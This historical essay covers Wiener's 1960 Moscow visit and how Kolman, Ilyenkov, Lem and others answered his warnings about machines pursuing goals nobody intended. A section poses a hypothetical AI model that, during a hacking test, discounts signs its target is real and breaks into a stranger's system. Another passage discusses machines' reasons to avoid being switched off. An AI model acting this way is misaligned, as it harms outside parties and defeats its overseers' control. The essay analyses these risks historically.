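Wiener came to Moscow in the summer of 1960 for the first congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, along with more than 1,200 other scientists. Fet (2012), in *From the History of Russian Computer Science*, describes a lecture at the Polytechnic Museum so crowded that people sat on the stairs, and Wiener had to repeat it three days later. *Literaturnaya gazeta*, which had mocked him in 1950, printed a friendly interview. On 5 July he met Soviet philosophers at the office of *Voprosy filosofii*,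 which had published Materialist's attack, and the journal printed a record of the discussion. The magazine *Priroda* (Nature) published a conversation with him about cybernetics and human beings, which the second Russian edition of *Cybernetics* included as an appendix.

### What Wiener feared

Seven weeks before the congress, the American journal *Science* had printed Wiener's fullest recent warning, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from it, that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

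His main evidence was a program that learned to play draughts. This kind of program scores a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and the freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. Between games it adjusts the weights to best fit the games it has won. Suppose it starts by giving three points for each extra piece and one for each extra available move. It will then choose a one-piece lead (3 points) over two more available moves (2 points). If past games lead it to give two points for a piece and four for a move, it will choose the moves, by 8 points to 2, and its programmer may not know why. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a program of this type could beat the person who wrote it.

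Wiener thought people could probably work out what any machine had done, but perhaps only long afterwards. The power to stop a machine is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to use it. He compared operators without this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. An owner who sets a bottle factory to produce as much as possible may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before anyone realises that production should have stopped six months earlier.

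Wiener's most alarming example was a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. It would have to learn from war games, because humanity might not survive enough real nuclear wars to teach it. Its decisions would then depend on how the game counted victory. If the game awarded ten points for each enemy base destroyed and deducted one for each home city lost, a machine that gave up nine cities to destroy one base would come out a point ahead. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

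### Kolman on the golem

Soviet authors had answered this question before Wiener arrived. *Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?*, the 1953 attack by "Materialist", opens by accusing Western sociologists of making a fetish of technology. Some blamed machines for war, unemployment and economic crises, and wanted to return to primitive life. Others expected machines to remove all the conflicts of capitalism. Materialist thought that both groups were defending capitalism by shifting attention from it to machines.

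Kolman later used this argument against Wiener, whom he admired. In the essay that Berg and colleagues printed in 1968, he quotes Wiener's version of the golem legend. A rabbi in the time of the emperor Rudolf II makes a clay servant to chop wood and carry water, and brings it to life by putting a note with God's name in its mouth. One day he goes out and forgets to remove the note. The golem chops up his furniture, floods his rooms and threatens the whole area until the rabbi destroys it.

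Wiener, as Kolman quotes him, argued that society might fall apart even if the machines never rebelled, because complicated devices need highly educated people to look after them, and educated people are less willing to submit to someone else's will. Kolman replied that any revolt against automation would be due entirely to capitalism, which dehumanises workers. In a communist society, he argued, people would consciously accept collective discipline, and the will of the collective would become their own.

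He gave the same answer about war. Wiener feared that cybernetics would help to destroy humanity, much as Einstein worried about nuclear weapons, but in Kolman's view he never fully understood that the social structure was guilty, not science. (Kolman says that Wiener told him of this fear in Naples in the autumn of 1964. Wiener had died that March, so the date, at least, is wrong.)

Wiener had given such readers some encouragement with his novel *The Tempter*, about a scientist torn between ideals and a career in American industry. In 1963 the Armenian astronomer Viktor Ambartsumian wrote to him that people in the Soviet Union had almost forgotten the days of private companies. Ambartsumian hoped to publish a translation so that the young could learn about such moral conflicts, but it never appeared.

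Kolman was right about a good deal. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that unemployment caused by automation was no longer conjecture. Whether displaced workers become poor depends largely on how a society shares what the machines produce. One also does not have to be a Marxist to blame the user. *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), an American magazine feature, reports that Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a computer to a knife, which people can use to eat or to kill and which nobody would think of banning.

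But Kolman never dealt with the part of the story where the golem, unlike a knife that its owner has put down, kept working. The rabbi wanted only firewood and water. His mistake was to leave the golem working with nobody there to stop it, and a communist who did the same would also have caused a flood.

Soviet planners knew this problem well. In 1959 Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured their output in tonnes. The managers acted like the machine in Wiener's bottle factory, following an order in a way that produced something nobody wanted, even though the factories had no capitalist owners.

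Kolman came close to admitting that changing ownership was not enough. He wrote that a scientifically controlled communist society would need information that flows equally well upwards and downwards with little distortion, feedback that corrects mistakes, and local units that can respond to local conditions instead of following a rigid programme. These are sensible requirements, but abolishing private property does not meet them. Gerovitch describes a Soviet economy in which officials sent false reports to the centre, so it did not meet even the first requirement.

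### Ilyenkov's idols and Lem's reply

Ilyenkov's version of the social argument depends less on who owns the machines than other versions do. He regarded thinking as something people do together with the things they have made, so he saw a machine's abilities as human abilities stored in a thing. People who worship the machine have handed their own powers over to it and treat those powers as if they came from somewhere else. This is what he meant by an idol, and it is why the Black Box in his satire turns out to be empty.

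He thought revolutionaries could make this mistake as well as capitalists. His last book, *Lenin's Dialectics and the Metaphysics of Positivism* (1980), which Chukhrov counts among his writings on machine intelligence, mainly attacks Aleksandr Bogdanov, an early Bolshevik. If a revolutionary could idolize technology, a revolution would not necessarily stop people from doing so.

Ilyenkov's argument applies well to someone who trusts a computer merely because it is a computer. It applies less well to the people in Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, who follow a machine's advice because they have overruled it several times and regretted it, not because they are superstitious. They cannot simply take back the power to plan their economy, because the economy has become too complicated for them to plan and the machine has some abilities they never had.

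Lem thought machines would be hard to control whoever owned them. He was writing in socialist Poland, where the state already owned most of industry. The steel mill in his example has private owners, but his machine for governing the economy works for a whole society and still does harm that neither it nor its supervisors predict. A new owner can give the machine a better goal, but that doesn't show what the machine will do to achieve it. Konior quotes Lem's view that a civilisation includes both what its people wanted together and "what was never anyone's intention".

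Ownership still matters, because the owner decides what the machine is for and who can stop it. A firm that fears its rivals may be slow to stop a profitable machine. But Kolman's remedy deals with bad goals, so it doesn't solve Lem's problem, which remains even when the goals are good.

### An imagined break-in

A hypothetical case shows where these views differ. Suppose a company is testing how well an AI model can break into computers. The testers give it a practice target and tell it that it is in a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The model finds signs that its surroundings are real, gives them little weight and breaks into a stranger's system. It hides nothing and pursues only the task it was given.

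Kolman could correctly say that people had set the task and that the model had no aim of its own, but this would not protect the owner of the system the model entered. He might add that competition had made the testers careless. Competition could well do that, but a state laboratory can also misconfigure a network.

Ilyenkov could object that the testers left the model to judge whether a target was real, when people should have made that decision. The objection is fair, although these testers don't worship the machine and only believe it is cut off from the internet.

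Wiener's article fits the case best. The testers want a simulated attack, and the model carries out the attack without the simulation that would have made it harmless. A machine that learns war from games may likewise treat a real war as a game. Lem's story of the tooth medicine fits less well, because the machine in it did harm through ignorance of genetics. The model in the security test has some of the evidence it needs but discounts it, so giving it more information might not be enough.

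### Which later ideas the Eastern authors had

The other Western text that people usually treat as a starting point for modern worries about AI is "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

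| Idea | Wiener (1960) or Good (1965) | Soviet and Eastern European authors |
|---|---|---|
| A machine carries out an order in a way nobody wanted | Wiener's bottle factory and war game | Dneprov's "Suema" (1958), Lem's economic ruler (1964), Benedikt's use of "The Monkey's Paw" (1978) |
| People cannot follow what the machine is doing | Wiener: perhaps not until it is too late | Lem: perhaps never |
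| People come to depend on the machine | Wiener's clever slave who governs the master | Lem's machines whose advice nobody can check |
| Machines build better machines | Good's intelligence explosion | Kolmogorov's question about evolving machines (1961), Lem's Golem, which rebuilds itself |

Lem went further than Wiener on opacity and dependence. Wiener worried mainly about speed, so slower machines or longer pauses might still let people catch up. Lem argued that a theory might be too long for any person to understand, however much time they had. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. He pictured a Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman, and remarked that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. This comparison makes dependence look like a struggle between two wills, whereas Lem's advisers need no will of their own because people obey them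 voluntarily.

Good made the clearer argument about self-improvement. Kolmogorov asked whether machines could evolve into much better ones, and Dneprov's crabs did so by fighting over metal, but neither writer argued that each improvement would make the next one easier. Golem XIV comes closest to that argument, but Lem published it several years after Good's paper and was more interested in the gaps between levels of intelligence than in how fast a machine might move through them. Wiener saw no definite limit to how far machines could rise, but expected the brain to remain better at some level "for a long time at least".

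Two important later ideas are largely missing from both sides' arguments. The first is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since both help it reach the goal. Dneprov's crabs gather metal only because their inventor built them to, and Golem promises not to defend itself. The second is a method for giving a learning machine a purpose that nobody can write down exactly, and for checking that it has acquired the right one. Wiener said that we must give the machine the right purpose but did not say how, and Good hoped that the machine would tell us. Lem did see, in "Golem XIV", that a machine could pass every test of its morals without this making the next machine any safer for its makers.

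### How independent were they?

Lem and the others knew Western work on cybernetics and did not discover these dangers independently. Lem had learned English from Wiener's *Cybernetics* and took the idea of the intelligence amplifier from Ashby. Benedikt knew that Wiener liked to tell "The Monkey's Paw", and Kolmogorov had written a preface to a book by Ashby. Good also knew others in the field. He had worked with Turing during the war, and he, Turing and Ashby belonged to the Ratio Club, a small London dining club for people interested in cybernetics. Wiener in turn credited the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler with foreseeing that machines might come to dominate people.

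In the early 1940s Wiener and Kolmogorov independently worked out much the same mathematics for predicting a signal from its past. Wiener told *Literaturnaya gazeta* that when he read Kolmogorov's papers he sometimes felt he was reading his own thoughts, and that Kolmogorov felt the same about his. But they disagreed about the danger of machines, since Kolmogorov treated the fear of them as little more than wounded pride.

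Lem did work out some things for himself. *Summa Technologiae* appeared a year before Good's paper, so he cannot have taken anything from it, and his account of advice that people are sensible to follow but unable to check goes well beyond Wiener's article. But he, Good and Wiener drew on the same few books and people, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right than it would be if their sources had been different.
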